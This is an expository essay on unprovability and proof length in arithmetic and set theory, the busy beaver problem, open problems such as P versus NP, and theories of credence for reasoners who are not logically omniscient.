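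*The cohesive and stable Ramsey theorems and proof size* adds each part to the same weak theory. The cohesive part greatly shortens proofs of some finite consistency statements, while the stable part shortens proofs of a broad class of sentences by at most a polynomial factor. The same polynomial limit holds for the principle that every partial order on the whole numbers has an infinite set whose members are either all comparable or all incomparable. For that principle, the difference comes from finite combinatorics. Guaranteeing m points with all pairs in one colour takes exponentially many points for arbitrary colourings, but only polynomially many for colourings that come from partial orders.

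Logicians sometimes know that a translation exists but have no practical way to carry it out. Pakhomov (2026), in *Lévy–Montague reflection is Π¹₁-conservative over WKL₀*, adds a strong principle about sets of numbers to a weak theory and proves that this makes no new sentences about numbers alone provable. So if such a sentence has a proof that uses the principle, a search through the weak theory's proofs will eventually find one too. But Pakhomov's argument uses an uncountable structure and does not convert one proof into the other. Whether more elementary methods are enough remains open.

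### How the difference looks from within PA

Suppose a reasoner accepts only proofs in PA and has checked every proof of up to 10²⁰ symbols, which is far beyond any actual search. It has found no proof of either the six-label sentence or Friedman's general sentence about every k. Only the first has a proof in PA, but the reasoner can't tell that from the failed searches. Both sentences follow quickly from Kruskal's theorem in second-order arithmetic.

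Knowing that the six-label sentence is a search statement helps only a little. The reasoner can conclude that PA proves the sentence if it is true, but still has to find out whether it is true, and running the search is infeasible.

Assuming the negation of the six-label sentence and looking for a contradiction does not help either. PA plus the negation is inconsistent, but any derivation of a contradiction from it gives a proof of the sentence that is not much longer, so the shortest such derivation is about as enormous as the shortest proof. A reasoner could adopt the false axiom and never derive a contradiction, just as with the negation of an independent sentence.

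A short proof in second-order arithmetic settles the question only for someone who trusts the theory not to prove false search statements. The reasoner cannot check this case by calculation, because n is far too large to reach.

It is unclear how often ordinary mathematical questions have enormous proofs in one system and short proofs in another. In 1998, Pudlak wrote that logicians could prove lower bounds on proof length only for artificial statements, or for natural ones in very weak systems. For example, showing that the four-colour theorem has no short proof in ZF seemed a very distant goal. Friedman's tree sentences are about ordinary finite objects, but he designed them to be hard to prove. In 1998, he called it "morally certain" that some simple statements have short proofs from axioms about extremely large infinite sets, but no proof in ZFC with fewer than 2^[1000] symbols. He had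 not yet worked out an example, because he wanted to find more natural statements first.

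## From 1963 to 2026: How long-open problems turned out

Logicians constructed most of the sentences known to be unprovable, or provable only at enormous length. Mathematicians posed the continuum hypothesis, Fermat's last theorem and the Riemann hypothesis because they wanted to know the answers, and each stayed open for more than 80 years. ZFC, if consistent, neither proves nor refutes the continuum hypothesis, while the other two have proofs. Such cases are the most direct evidence of what a long failure to find a proof indicates.

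### Two questions that ZFC does not settle

Two sets have the same size if one can pair off their members. After proving that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, Georg Cantor conjectured in 1878 that no set of real numbers has a size in between. Hilbert put this conjecture, the *continuum hypothesis*, first on his list of open problems in 1900.

Gödel showed in 1938 that ZFC cannot refute the continuum hypothesis. From any model of set theory, he kept only the sets that can be defined, stage by stage, from earlier ones. These sets satisfy the axioms of ZFC and include few enough real numbers for the hypothesis to hold. In 1963 Paul Cohen used a method called *forcing* to show that ZFC cannot prove the hypothesis either. He started with a countable model and added new sets of whole numbers. A finite list of members and non-members gives partial information about such a set, and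 every fact about the enlarged model follows from some finite amount of this information. Cohen could therefore check that the axioms still held after he added enough new sets to make the hypothesis false. Both results assume that the axioms are consistent.

Thoralf Skolem had suggested in 1922 that the axioms of the time probably did not settle the continuum hypothesis, because they do not determine which sets exist. Gödel predicted in 1947 that the hypothesis would prove independent. He reasoned similarly that both the definable sets and arbitrary collections seem to satisfy the axioms. Neither argued from how long mathematicians had searched for an answer.

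Cohen also proved that the axiom of choice is independent of the other axioms. UA.NEWS's *AI has deciphered 1,000 pages of mathematician Kurt Gödel's notes* reports that Gödel had come close to a proof about 20 years earlier. Jan von Plato of the University of Helsinki found the attempt in Gödel's notebooks with the help of AI in 2026. It was missing one step because of an error in a definition, and Gödel had formulated that step correctly in notes from two years before.

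The Whitehead problem comes from algebra and is not explicitly about the sizes of sets. An Abelian group is *free* if it has a basis, a set of elements that can be added and subtracted to produce every element of the group in exactly one way. If A is free, then whenever a group B maps onto A and the elements sent to zero form a copy of the integers, B contains a copy of A that the map carries back onto A. J. H. C. Whitehead asked in the early 1950s whether only free groups have this property. Karl Stein soon proved that the answer is yes for countable groups.

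In 1974 Saharon Shelah proved that ZFC does not settle the question for uncountable groups. If Gödel's model of definable sets contains every set, every group with the property is free. If the continuum hypothesis fails and a principle called Martin's axiom holds, some group with the property is not free. Both assumptions are consistent with ZFC if ZFC is consistent, so algebraists had failed for twenty years because ZFC could neither prove nor disprove the claim.

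### Problems that had proofs after all

Around 1637 Pierre de Fermat claimed that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. By 1993 number theorists had used computers to confirm this for every exponent up to four million. Ken Ribet had shown in 1986 that a counterexample would yield an *elliptic curve* (a curve given by a certain type of cubic equation) that lacks a property called modularity. In 1994 Andrew Wiles, with help from Richard Taylor on the last gap, finished a proof that all elliptic curves of the relevant kind are modular, which proved Fermat's claim for all exponents. Much of the theory Wiles used dates from after 1950, so earlier generations had searched for a proof without the necessary concepts.

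On 10 August 2026, Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* reported that Claude had tried and failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although a research version of the model had improved a bound on how many zeros of the zeta function obey it. On 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof he had found with Claude. One week earlier, forecasters had still expected a solution in 2035, according to Eliezer Yudkowsky, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*. The result was less surprising than its timing, because mathematicians had widely assumed for decades that the hypothesis was true, as Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* notes.

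Leading experts have misjudged how long a proof would take. Carl Ludwig Siegel recalled a lecture from around 1920 in which Hilbert said he hoped to live to see a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hilbert thought the youngest listeners might live to see a proof of Fermat's last theorem, but that nobody in the room would see a proof that 2^√2 is transcendental, meaning that it is not a root of any nonzero polynomial with whole-number coefficients. Rodion Kuzmin proved that 2^√2 is transcendental in 1930. Fermat's last theorem was proved in 1994, when the Riemann hypothesis was still open, so the order was the reverse of what Hilbert expected.

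Spektrum's *Fleißige Biber* reports that many experts long thought the fifth busy beaver value, BB(5), might lie beyond the limits of mathematical methods, and quotes Aaronson's recollection of wondering whether anyone would ever know it for certain. BB(n) is the longest run of any n-state machine that halts. Its first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107, and Allen Brady published the proof of the fourth in 1983. An international group called bbchallenge settled BB(5) in 2024, 35 years after Marxen and Buntrock had found the record machine. In July 2026 Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate most of the proof from Coq into Lean, and the translation was complete by 25 July, according to the July issue of BusyBeaverWiki's monthly research report, *TMBR* (2026).

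None of these proofs immediately shows that its theorem is provable in ZFC. Rocq, formerly Coq, rests on principles stronger than ZF. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* says that a proof checked in Rocq need not have a counterpart in ZF, but that ZF can formalize everything used in the BB(5) proof. Lean's logic also goes beyond ZFC, and Wiles cited tools that formally assume more than ZFC, though Colin McLarty has since shown that much weaker theories are enough for those tools. Number theory seldom depends on the extra strength, so ZFC very probably proves the Riemann hypothesis too.

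A search for a proof can also fail because the statement is false. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeated ones. Brian Haselgrove disproved this in 1958 with an indirect argument that did not produce a counterexample. Minoru Tanaka found the smallest counterexample, 906,150,257, in 1980. Before 1958, the conjecture had held at every limit anyone had checked, as it would have if it were true but unproved. The Exponential Time Hypothesis had also been open for 27 years when AI models refuted it in October 2026.

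### What it would take to prove Goldbach's conjecture independent

Gödel's and Cohen's methods cannot show that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC. Each new model they produce has the same whole numbers as the model it starts from, so either both contain an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, or neither does. For the same reason, if ZFC plus the continuum hypothesis proves a statement about whole numbers, ZFC alone proves it too.

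A different method would face a further obstacle, because a proof that the conjecture is independent would also prove the conjecture. PA refutes every false no-counterexample statement, so any such statement that PA cannot refute must be true. This argument can be formalized in PA, so if φ is a no-counterexample statement and T contains PA, any theory U that contains PA and proves "φ is independent of T" also proves φ.

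U cannot be T or anything weaker, because a consistent T never proves that a sentence has no proof in T. A proof that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC would therefore need assumptions that ZFC cannot prove, and it would also give a proof of the conjecture from those assumptions.

Most independence proofs assume only that the theory is consistent. Suppose PA proves "if ZFC is consistent, then Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC". Then PA plus the axiom Con(ZFC) proves Goldbach's conjecture. A statement about sums of primes would follow from ZFC's consistency, even though it did not follow from ZFC's axioms. Nothing rules this out, but no known technique in number theory suggests such a connection. A proof of independence from PA alone would require less, since ZFC proves Con(PA) and could serve as U.

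The same obstacle makes the historical record hard to interpret. If Goldbach's conjecture is independent of ZFC, mathematicians may see only a problem that stays open. The fact that no famous problem about whole numbers has been proved independent is therefore weak evidence that all such problems can be proved or refuted.

### The smallest machines that ZFC cannot settle

Logicians do know many no-counterexample statements that ZFC cannot prove if it is consistent, and they can express some of them as quite small Turing machines. Yedidia and Aaronson (2016), in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory*, asked how small such a machine could be. Theirs had 7,910 states and relied on a combinatorial statement of Friedman's. Later ones look directly for a contradiction in ZF. BusyBeaverWiki records the progress:

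| Date | States | Found by |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew J. Wade |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira (a pseudonym), with ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

The results from October 2026 come with proofs in Rocq. If ZF cannot settle whether a machine halts, neither can ZFC, because adding the axiom of choice doesn't change which machines can be proved never to halt. The 215-state machine also holds the record for PA, since PA proves less than ZF about which machines never halt.

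If ZFC is sound, it therefore cannot determine BB(n) for any n from 215 upwards, but it can determine the values up to BB(5). The smallest n for which it fails is somewhere from 6 to 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that this smallest n is at most 20 for ZF and at most 10 for PA.

A machine's number of states is a poor guide to whether ZFC can prove if it halts. On 23 September 2026 Joseph M. Shunia published a 120-state machine that halts only if the Riemann hypothesis is false, according to the September 2026 issue of BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR*. Yedidia's 2016 machine for the same purpose had 5,372 states, according to Aaronson's *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*. Both machines express the same statement, and since November 2026 we know that neither ever halts. The record of 215 states likewise measures how compactly people and AI models can program a search through ZF's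 proofs, and does not show that a typical machine of that size is independent.

### The sixth busy beaver value

BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* reports a lower bound for the sixth Busy Beaver value, found in June 2025 by mxdys, a pseudonymous member of bbchallenge. The bound, which comes from accelerated simulation, is an exponential tower of tens. The height of that tower is a second tower of tens, whose height is a third tower of more than eight tens.

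The number of undecided six-state machines, counting equivalent ones once, fell from 964 on 8 September 2026 to 797 on 30 September and 608 on 30 October. According to the wiki, much of the September progress was due to AI. The last few machines are likely to be much harder. One of them, Antihydra, starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by 3/2, rounding down. It keeps a score that starts at zero, gains 2 for every even number in the sequence and loses 1 for every odd number. The machine halts if the score ever falls below zero.

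The score should rise by about one half per number on average if odd and even numbers occur like fair coin flips. Let r be the chance that the score ever falls one below its present level. The next number takes it there with probability 1/2. Otherwise the score rises by 2 and must then fall by 3, so r = 1/2 + r³/2, which gives r ≈ 0.618. From a score of 1,000, which is typical after 2,000 numbers, the chance of halting is r¹⁰⁰¹, or about 10⁻²⁰⁹. Researchers interviewed by Quanta Magazine (2025) considered it almost certain that Antihydra never halts, but had no proof and did not expect BB(6) to be known soon.

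The calculation treats a fixed sequence as if it were random, and nobody has justified that step. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, which says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you keep halving it when it is even and tripling it and adding one when it is odd. In 2013 John Conway argued that simple statements of this type may be true but unprovable. His example was a rule that, applied repeatedly to the number 8, seems to produce a sequence that grows without limit, although he could not prove that it never returns to 8. Freeman Dyson had made a similar suggestion in 2005 about the claim that reversing the digits of a power of two never gives a power of five. If such a statement is true only because of the apparent randomness of the digits, there may be nothing to base a proof on.

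However, structure can also seem absent because nobody has found it yet. Skelet #17 looked intractable for years until a special argument settled it. Google DeepMind and researchers at Cambridge have since built a system that finds and proves rules describing a machine's behaviour. iXBT's *ИИ Google DeepMind самостоятельно вывел и доказал математические закономерности для 11 машин* (2026) reports that the system did this for 11 six-state machines that nobody was known to have analysed. The rules are exact and checked in Lean, but they resemble the Collatz rule, and it is still unknown whether any of the 11 machines halts.

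### Is P versus NP independent?

People have suspected since the 1970s that P versus NP is independent. In 1976 Juris Hartmanis and John Hopcroft proved independence for a version of the problem in which algorithms may consult an *oracle*, a source of free answers to a fixed set of questions. They described an oracle for which ZFC, if consistent, cannot determine whether P equals NP. The program defining the oracle searches for a ZFC proof of either answer and, if it finds one, chooses its later replies to make the opposite true. Since it never finds a proof, it always replies "no", which doesn't help any algorithm. ZFC cannot prove that the oracle is useless, so the independence comes from how the oracle is described, and we learn nothing from it about P and NP themselves.

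Aaronson's 2003 survey *Is P Versus NP Formally Independent?* covers this result and several others that are harder to dismiss. In 1995, Alexander Razborov proved that if sufficiently good pseudorandom generators exist, a weak theory of arithmetic cannot prove that SAT requires large circuits. Although the theory is much weaker than PA, it can formalize many of the arguments complexity theorists had used for simpler problems. A proof of P ≠ NP may therefore need stronger principles than those arguments did, but Razborov's result does not show that PA or ZFC is too weak.

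The survey also describes an obstacle to proving independence from PA. Apart from consistency statements and their relatives, the sentences that logicians have shown independent of PA, such as the Paris–Harrington principle, remain unprovable even with every true no-counterexample statement added to PA as an axiom. Shai Ben-David and Shai Halevi proved that if P ≠ NP is unprovable in this enlarged theory, then SAT is solvable in barely more than polynomial time for infinitely many input lengths. Proving P ≠ NP independent of PA this way would therefore come close to proving that P = NP, which few complexity theorists believe.

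P ≠ NP means that for every program and every polynomial time limit, there is some formula on which the program gives a wrong answer or runs out of time. This is not a no-counterexample statement, so a proof of its independence would not reveal whether it is true. It can be strengthened into one, for example "for every n above a million, no circuit with at most n^(log n) gates solves SAT for formulas of length n". Each n would then require only a finite check, though an impossibly long one, and a proof that this stronger statement is independent would also prove P ≠ NP.

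Nobody has proved P ≠ NP, P = NP, or that either PA or ZFC leaves the question undecided.

### OpenAI's 4,000 problems and the missing denominator

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published results from a model that it had given about 4,000 research problems. The model solved or made progress on 372 of them, about 9%. According to therandomarchivist's *The Day Proofs Became Cheap*, the average result took as much computing effort as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro.

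The roughly 3,600 other problems should not all be counted as candidates for independence, because a few hours of search can miss a proof that is long or needs a new concept. Some may require a construction or a better bound, so there is nothing to call provable or unprovable until someone proposes a specific answer. A full proof can also come soon after a partial result. Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics* reports that on the day of the release OpenAI announced a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis. Anthropic's proof of the full hypothesis came 45 days later.

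An earlier experiment directly measured how often a search can miss something that exists. Javier Gómez-Serrano and colleagues ran the AI system AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, most of which ask for the best example of something. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved on the best known solution for 23 problems, matched it for 36, and fell short on the other 8. In those 8 cases, about 12% of the total, the search missed a better solution that mathematicians already knew.

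Few announcements of solved problems mention the failed attempts on others. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, from the summer of 2026, presented ten successes on long-open problems. Willison (2026) pointed out in *1st August 2026* that the company had not said how many other problems it had tried and failed to solve. Histories of mathematics have a similar bias toward solved problems, because people remember Fermat's last theorem partly for its dramatic ending.

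Using a list drawn up in advance avoids choosing problems by their outcome. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a prize for each of seven problems. At least three now have answers: Grigori Perelman proved the Poincaré conjecture in 2003, and AI contributed to the solutions of the Navier–Stokes problem and the Riemann hypothesis in 2026. None turned out to be independent, but the first problem on Hilbert's 1900 list did. Both lists are short, however, and the people who compiled them chose problems they considered important and hoped someone would solve.

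Even a large and fair list of problems would not show exactly how common independence is, because those still open may be independent, or provable or refutable but not yet settled. Suppose that mathematicians list 1,000 yes-or-no questions about whole numbers and after 50 years have proved or refuted 600 of them. Any number of the other 400 could be independent, so the share of independent questions on the original list could be anything from 0 to 40%. If nobody has a method for proving such questions independent, that upper limit will fall only when someone proves or refutes another question.

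Independence is easier to establish for questions about infinite sets, because mathematicians have used forcing to prove many of them independent after searches for a proof failed. But an estimate of how often open problems are independent would be far too high for arithmetic if it were based on those questions, and could be too low if it were based on the settled problems of number theory.

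## From 1950: Degrees of belief for reasoners who have not finished deducing

Researchers who consider it almost certain that Antihydra never halts have no proof, and the record of solved problems gives no reliable estimate of how likely a proof is to exist. They still have a *credence*, or degree of belief, that it never halts, and some credences seem more reasonable than others. Ordinary probability theory does not help them choose one, because it gives the statement probability 1 if PA proves it and 0 if PA refutes it, even if nobody ever finds the proof.

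### Why every theorem has probability 1

If A implies B, the probability of B is the probability of A plus the probability that B is true without A, so B is at least as probable as A. Suppose a reasoner is certain of the axioms of a theory T, and let φ be a theorem of T. A proof of φ uses only finitely many axioms. Their conjunction has probability 1 and implies φ, so φ also has probability 1.

A reasoner must be certain of every theorem, however long its proof. S(10¹⁰⁰), whose proofs in PA all have at least 10¹⁰⁰ symbols, must be as certain as 1 + 1 = 2. Philosophers call this requirement *logical omniscience*. In *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory*, Garber finds it absurd that a rational person is allowed not to know how many volumes the Library of Congress has but must know the least prime above one million (1,000,003).

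A coherent reasoner who is certain of PA's axioms can be unsure only of sentences that are independent of PA. So a credence of 0.9 in Goldbach's conjecture breaks the laws of probability unless the conjecture is independent, and few people who are 90% sure of it mean to imply that it is. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, concludes that coherence is too strong to describe uncertainty about the digits of π. Coherent probabilities amount to weights on all the ways of completing a theory. Mercier, Lopez-Wild and Spiegel (2026), in *At the Edge of Putnam's Program*, show that natural versions of these probabilities for arithmetic are not computable.

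### A bet that loses in every possible case

A common defence of the laws of probability is the *Dutch book argument*. It assumes that a reasoner with credence p in a sentence will pay up to p dollars for a bet that pays $1 if the sentence is true, and will sell such a bet for p dollars or more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* defines a Dutch book as a combination of bets from which a sure loss follows by deductive logic alone.

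Suppose A implies B, but a reasoner has credence 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B. A bookmaker sells the reasoner a bet that pays a dollar if A is true, for 60 cents, and buys from the reasoner a bet that pays a dollar if B is true, for 40 cents. The reasoner is then 20 cents down and cannot win it back, because whenever the bet on A pays out, the reasoner owes the bookmaker a dollar on B.

A similar argument uses accuracy instead of money. It counts a true sentence as 1 and a false one as 0, squares the difference between each credence and that value, and adds up the squares. Credences of 0.5 in both sentences would have a smaller total error in every possible case:

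| Case | Reasoner's gain from the two bets | Error with credences 0.6 and 0.4 | Error with credences 0.5 and 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B both true | −$0.20 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| A false, B true | −$1.20 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| A and B both false | −$0.20 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| A true, B false (impossible, since A implies B) | +$0.80 | 0.32 | 0.50 |

Someone who cannot see that A implies B has no reason to leave out the last row. To that person the bets look like an ordinary gamble, with a chance of winning 80 cents. The bookmaker can be sure of a profit only if he or she knows that A implies B.

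One can reply that such a loss is worse than bad luck because thinking alone would have prevented it. This reply is convincing when the implication takes one line to prove, but no feasible amount of thinking would determine the googolth digit of π. The argument shows that an incoherent reasoner can lose money for certain, but not that the reasoner could have found this out. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a trading criterion that keeps the bets but limits the bookmaker to strategies that a computer can carry out efficiently.

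### Changing one's mind by thinking

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on codebreaking during the Second World War, accepted in his 1950 book *Probability and the Weighing of Evidence* that probabilities can change through thought alone. He later called such probabilities "evolving" and then "dynamic". One of his examples was chess, where the position already determines the result of perfect play, but the probability a player assigns to winning can reasonably change as the player analyses further.

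On this view, coherence is a goal, and a reasoner who discovers an implication adjusts the credences that conflict with it. Garber objects that this gives very little guidance. Suppose someone has credence 0.3 in "H and E", 0.2 in "H without E", 0.3 in "E without H" and 0.2 in "neither", and then learns that H implies E. The 0.2 for "H without E" must move to the other cases. If it all goes to "H and E", the credence in H stays at 0.5, and if it all goes to the cases without H, the credence in H falls to 0.3. Either result is coherent, and so is a rise in the credence in H.

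On Good's view, a reasoner's credence in an independent sentence can keep changing for as long as the reasoner thinks about it. Credence in a theorem can also keep changing until the reasoner finds a proof, so the reasoner cannot tell from these changes whether a sentence is independent or a theorem not yet proved.

In 1967 Leonard Savage, whose axioms for rational choice were among the best-known foundations for the theory, pointed out that a person who has to bet money on a remote digit of π can comply fully with the theory only by computing the digit, even if the computation costs more than the prize. He asked whether the theory could be improved by allowing for this cost. He suspected that the attempt would lead to paradox, but could not prove it. One difficulty is that working out whether a calculation is worth its cost also takes calculation. And if the bet is on a sentence independent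 of a mathematical theory, no deduction from that theory will settle it.

### Learning that one sentence implies another

Ian Hacking responded to Savage in the same issue of *Philosophy of Science*. He replaced the logically possible cases in the Dutch book argument with *personally possible* ones, those the person has not yet ruled out. A logical truth must then have probability 1 only if the person knows it is a logical truth. The probabilities of A and B must add up to the probability of "A or B" only if the person knows that A and B cannot both be true. In the betting example, credences of 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B are permissible until the person sees that A implies B. That rules out the last row of the table, so B must be at least as probable as A.

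Hacking's conditions permit any credence in a sentence that someone has neither proved nor refuted, whether or not the sentence is independent. This is fair to a person who cannot tell whether it is, but it gives no guidance, since 0.001 and 0.999 are equally acceptable credences in Goldbach's conjecture. Learning that a sentence is independent does not always determine a credence. A person who learned that Goldbach's conjecture is independent of PA, and knew why independent no-counterexample statements are true, would have to raise their credence in it to 1. But any credence would still be allowed in the continuum hypothesis, which is not a no-counterexample statement.

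Garber's 1983 proposal came out of a puzzle about scientific evidence. Under the Bayesian rule of *conditionalization*, a reasoner who learns evidence E changes the credence in a hypothesis H to the old probability of "H and E" divided by the old probability of E. If the reasoner was already certain of E, the credence in H stays the same. Yet Einstein's confidence in his theory of gravity grew in 1915 because it explained an irregularity in Mercury's orbit that astronomers had known about for more than half a century. According to Garber, Einstein's new evidence was that his equations implied the irregularity.

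To allow for such discoveries, Garber adds "A implies B" to the reasoner's language as a separate sentence. The laws of probability then apply to it as a single unit, whatever its internal structure. He requires only that B be true whenever A and "A implies B" are both true, and he shows that a reasoner can meet this condition and remain unsure of the implication. The reasoner can then conditionalize on logical discoveries in the same way as on observations.

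In a comment below Yuan's article, the philosopher David Corfield gives a numerical example. Someone has derived a formula for the area of the curved surface of a cone with its tip cut off, and is 50% sure that it is right. A friend then points out that for a height of zero the formula gives the correct area of a flat ring. Suppose the person had given a 10% probability to the formula being wrong but still passing this test. The formula then had a 60% chance of passing, so seeing it pass raises the person's credence in it to 0.5/0.6, or about 83%. A logically omniscient reasoner would have known the result in advance and learned nothing from the test.

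The reasoner in Garber's system must still be certain of every formula that a truth table would verify, however large the table. In *Putting on the Garber Style?*, Howson argues that no approach of this kind can solve the puzzle about old evidence, and that ordinary Bayesian theory can already solve it. Even if Howson is right about Einstein, mathematicians need credences in implications they have not proved.

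A reasoner can also use Garber's device to express doubt about whether a proof exists. Suppose a reasoner who trusts PA gives "PA proves φ" a probability of 0.5 and "PA refutes φ" a probability of 0.2. The remaining 0.3 is the probability that φ is independent. The credence in φ itself must then be between 0.5 and 0.8, depending on how likely φ is to be true if it is independent. If φ is a no-counterexample statement, and the reasoner knows that such statements are true when they are independent, the credence must be exactly 0.8. However, the rules do not specify how to arrive at the 0.5 and the 0.2.

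### A digit of π before and after a lemma

Let d be the quadrillionth decimal digit of π, which is beyond the current record. Multiply π by the power of ten that makes d the first digit after the decimal point, and drop everything before the point. The result is a number x between 0 and 1, and d is 7 exactly when x is at least 0.7 and less than 0.8.

Before doing any calculation, a reasoner spreads credence evenly over the values of x, which gives each digit a probability of 10%. Suppose a rough calculation, with a proven limit on its rounding errors, then establishes the lemma that x is between 0.68 and 0.83. The digit must be 6, 7 or 8. The lemma had a probability of 0.15, including 0.10 for the values of x that make d equal to 7. Conditionalizing on the lemma therefore raises the credence in 7 to 0.10/0.15, or about 67%.

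Another reasoner started out, for no good reason, with a credence of only 1% in each of the digits 7, 8 and 9, and spread the other 97% evenly over the values of x below 0.7. The same lemma has a different effect:

| Digit | Even start: before | Even start: after | Uneven start: before | Uneven start: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 10% | 13% | 14% | 68% |
| 7 | 10% | 67% | 1% | 25% |
| 8 | 10% | 20% | 1% | 7% |
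| Any other | 70% | 0% | 84% | 0% |

Both reasoners satisfy Hacking's conditions throughout and conditionalize correctly. Hacking's conditions alone would allow any division of the 100% among the three remaining digits. Conditionalization determines the division, but only by carrying over the credences each reasoner had at the start.

If the calculation continues until 7 is the only digit left, both reasoners will be certain of 7, whatever probabilities they started with. No deduction from the theory ever forces such agreement about an independent sentence. Two people could prove the same theorems, conditionalize on each one, and still disagree about the sentence as much as they did at first.

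### Limits on sentences, effort and depth

In 2004 the logician Haim Gaifman proposed that a reasoner's probabilities should be relative to a limited stock of sentences, and that they have to respect only deductions that stay within the stock. Suppose C can be deduced from A only through B, and B is not in the stock. The reasoner may then consider C less probable than A. Once B is added, the reasoner must consider C at least as probable as A.

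No stock, however large, contains a proof or refutation of an independent sentence, so the sentence never has to have probability 0 or 1. Its probability may still have to fit with those of other sentences in the stock. For example, if the reasoner can deduce from Goldbach's conjecture that a particular even number is the sum of two primes, the conjecture can be no more probable than that claim. But a theorem whose proofs all lie outside the stock doesn't have to have probability 0 or 1 either, and the reasoner cannot tell whether a larger stock would change that.

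In 2021, Richard Pettigrew extended Hacking's approach to cover how credences should change. Suppose someone has credences in A, B and C, where C is the sentence "A or B". If they have not noticed this, they have eight personally possible cases, one for each way of making the three sentences true or false, and may have any credences, even a lower one in C than in A. Noticing the form of C rules out four of the cases. C must then be at least as probable as each of A and B, and its probability can be no more than the sum of theirs. If the person also learns that A and B cannot both be true, the probability of C must equal that sum.

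If the person has no sentence that expresses the discovery, ordinary conditionalization does not apply. Pettigrew's rule is to give the cases weights that reproduce the person's current credences, delete the cases the discovery rules out, and scale up the remaining weights. He proves that any other plan for changing credences exposes the person to a Dutch book, even counting only the personally possible cases.

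Someone who never thinks about logic rules nothing out and so breaks no rule, which invites the objection that this approach excuses laziness. Pettigrew answers the objection, as Hacking had, with a theorem that Good published in 1967. By the reasoner's own credences, information that takes no time or effort to get never makes a later decision worse on average, and often makes it better. A reasoner therefore ought to think whenever the expected benefit outweighs the time and effort involved.

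A reasoner with a credence of 10% that d is 7 should decline a bet that costs 30 cents and pays $1 if d is 7. But the reasoner could first calculate whether x is between 0.68 and 0.83. There is a 15% chance that it is, and the bet would then be worth about 37 cents more than its price. If not, d cannot be 7 and the reasoner declines as before. The calculation is therefore worth 0.15 × 37, or about 5.5 cents.

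Pettigrew's rule brings back logical omniscience for a reasoner who loses nothing by thinking. If such a reasoner also had no limit on speed, it could settle Goldbach's conjecture by checking every even number, even if the conjecture is independent of ZFC. A bounded reasoner has to estimate the chance that a proof search will succeed before working out what the search is worth. That chance is zero for an independent sentence, but the reasoner does not know this, and Pettigrew's rule does not determine what the estimate should be.

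Marcello D'Agostino and his colleagues have developed *depth-bounded logic*, which uses no probabilities and limits how many suppositions a reasoner may nest inside one another. At depth 0, the reasoner uses only information it already has, for example to conclude q from "p or q" and "not p". Deriving p from "p or q" and "p or not-q" takes depth 1. The reasoner supposes that q is true and gets p from the second premise, then supposes that q is false and gets p from the first. For any fixed depth, a computer can decide in polynomial time what follows, provided that the suppositions come from parts of the formulas involved. The time increases rapidly with depth.

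At each depth a formula is provable, refutable or neither, and "neither" includes both tautologies that need greater depth and formulas that are not tautologies. In propositional logic this uncertainty can always be resolved, because a formula with n variables never needs a depth greater than n. A reasoner who reaches depth n without finding a proof knows that there is none, although this may take about 2ⁿ cases. PA has no computable limit of this kind, by Church's theorem. The logic also has no degrees of belief, so it does not distinguish an unsettled formula that seems very likely from one that seems very unlikely.

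Schwarz points out that standard Bayesian models treat everything a person knows as instantly accessible, and thinks it is unclear whether a better general model exists. What people fail to notice may depend on details of how their minds work that can't be described simply in terms of belief.

### Where the starting numbers come from

Mathematicians have ways of choosing starting probabilities for some sentences. Yuan gives each possible value of a remote digit of π a probability of about 1/10, although nobody had proved, when he wrote, that all ten digits are equally common in the long run. He suggests a probability of about 1/ln N that an untested large number N is prime, because that is roughly how common primes are near N. For a 1,000-digit number, this is about 1 in 2,300. If the number turns out not to be divisible by 2, 3 or 5, the estimate rises to about 1 in 610, since those tests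 eliminate 11 out of every 15 numbers.

Experts also change their credences in response to evidence that neither proves nor refutes a conjecture. Corfield quotes the mathematician John Morgan, who says that experts had no consensus on the Poincaré conjecture until William Thurston proposed a much broader conjecture that implied it. Evidence for the broader conjecture then convinced them that both were true, although that evidence had nothing to do with Poincaré's. The evidence did not rule out that Poincaré's conjecture was false, so Hacking's conditions would have allowed the experts to keep their earlier credences. Conditionalization can describe this change only if a reasoner already has credences about how strongly such evidence supports the broader conjecture.

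The estimates for digits and primes are possible because each sentence belongs to an obvious family, and one can count or calculate how many members of that family are true. The right family for Goldbach's conjecture is much less clear. One could group it with other statements about primes that have passed every test so far, with conjectures that have stayed open for centuries, or with all simple statements that no counterexample exists, and each choice could suggest a different probability. Even an agreed family would not be enough to estimate the probability that the conjecture is independent, because nobody can count how many of the family's unsettled members are independent.

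## From 1964: Coherent probabilities for every sentence, and why they cannot be computed

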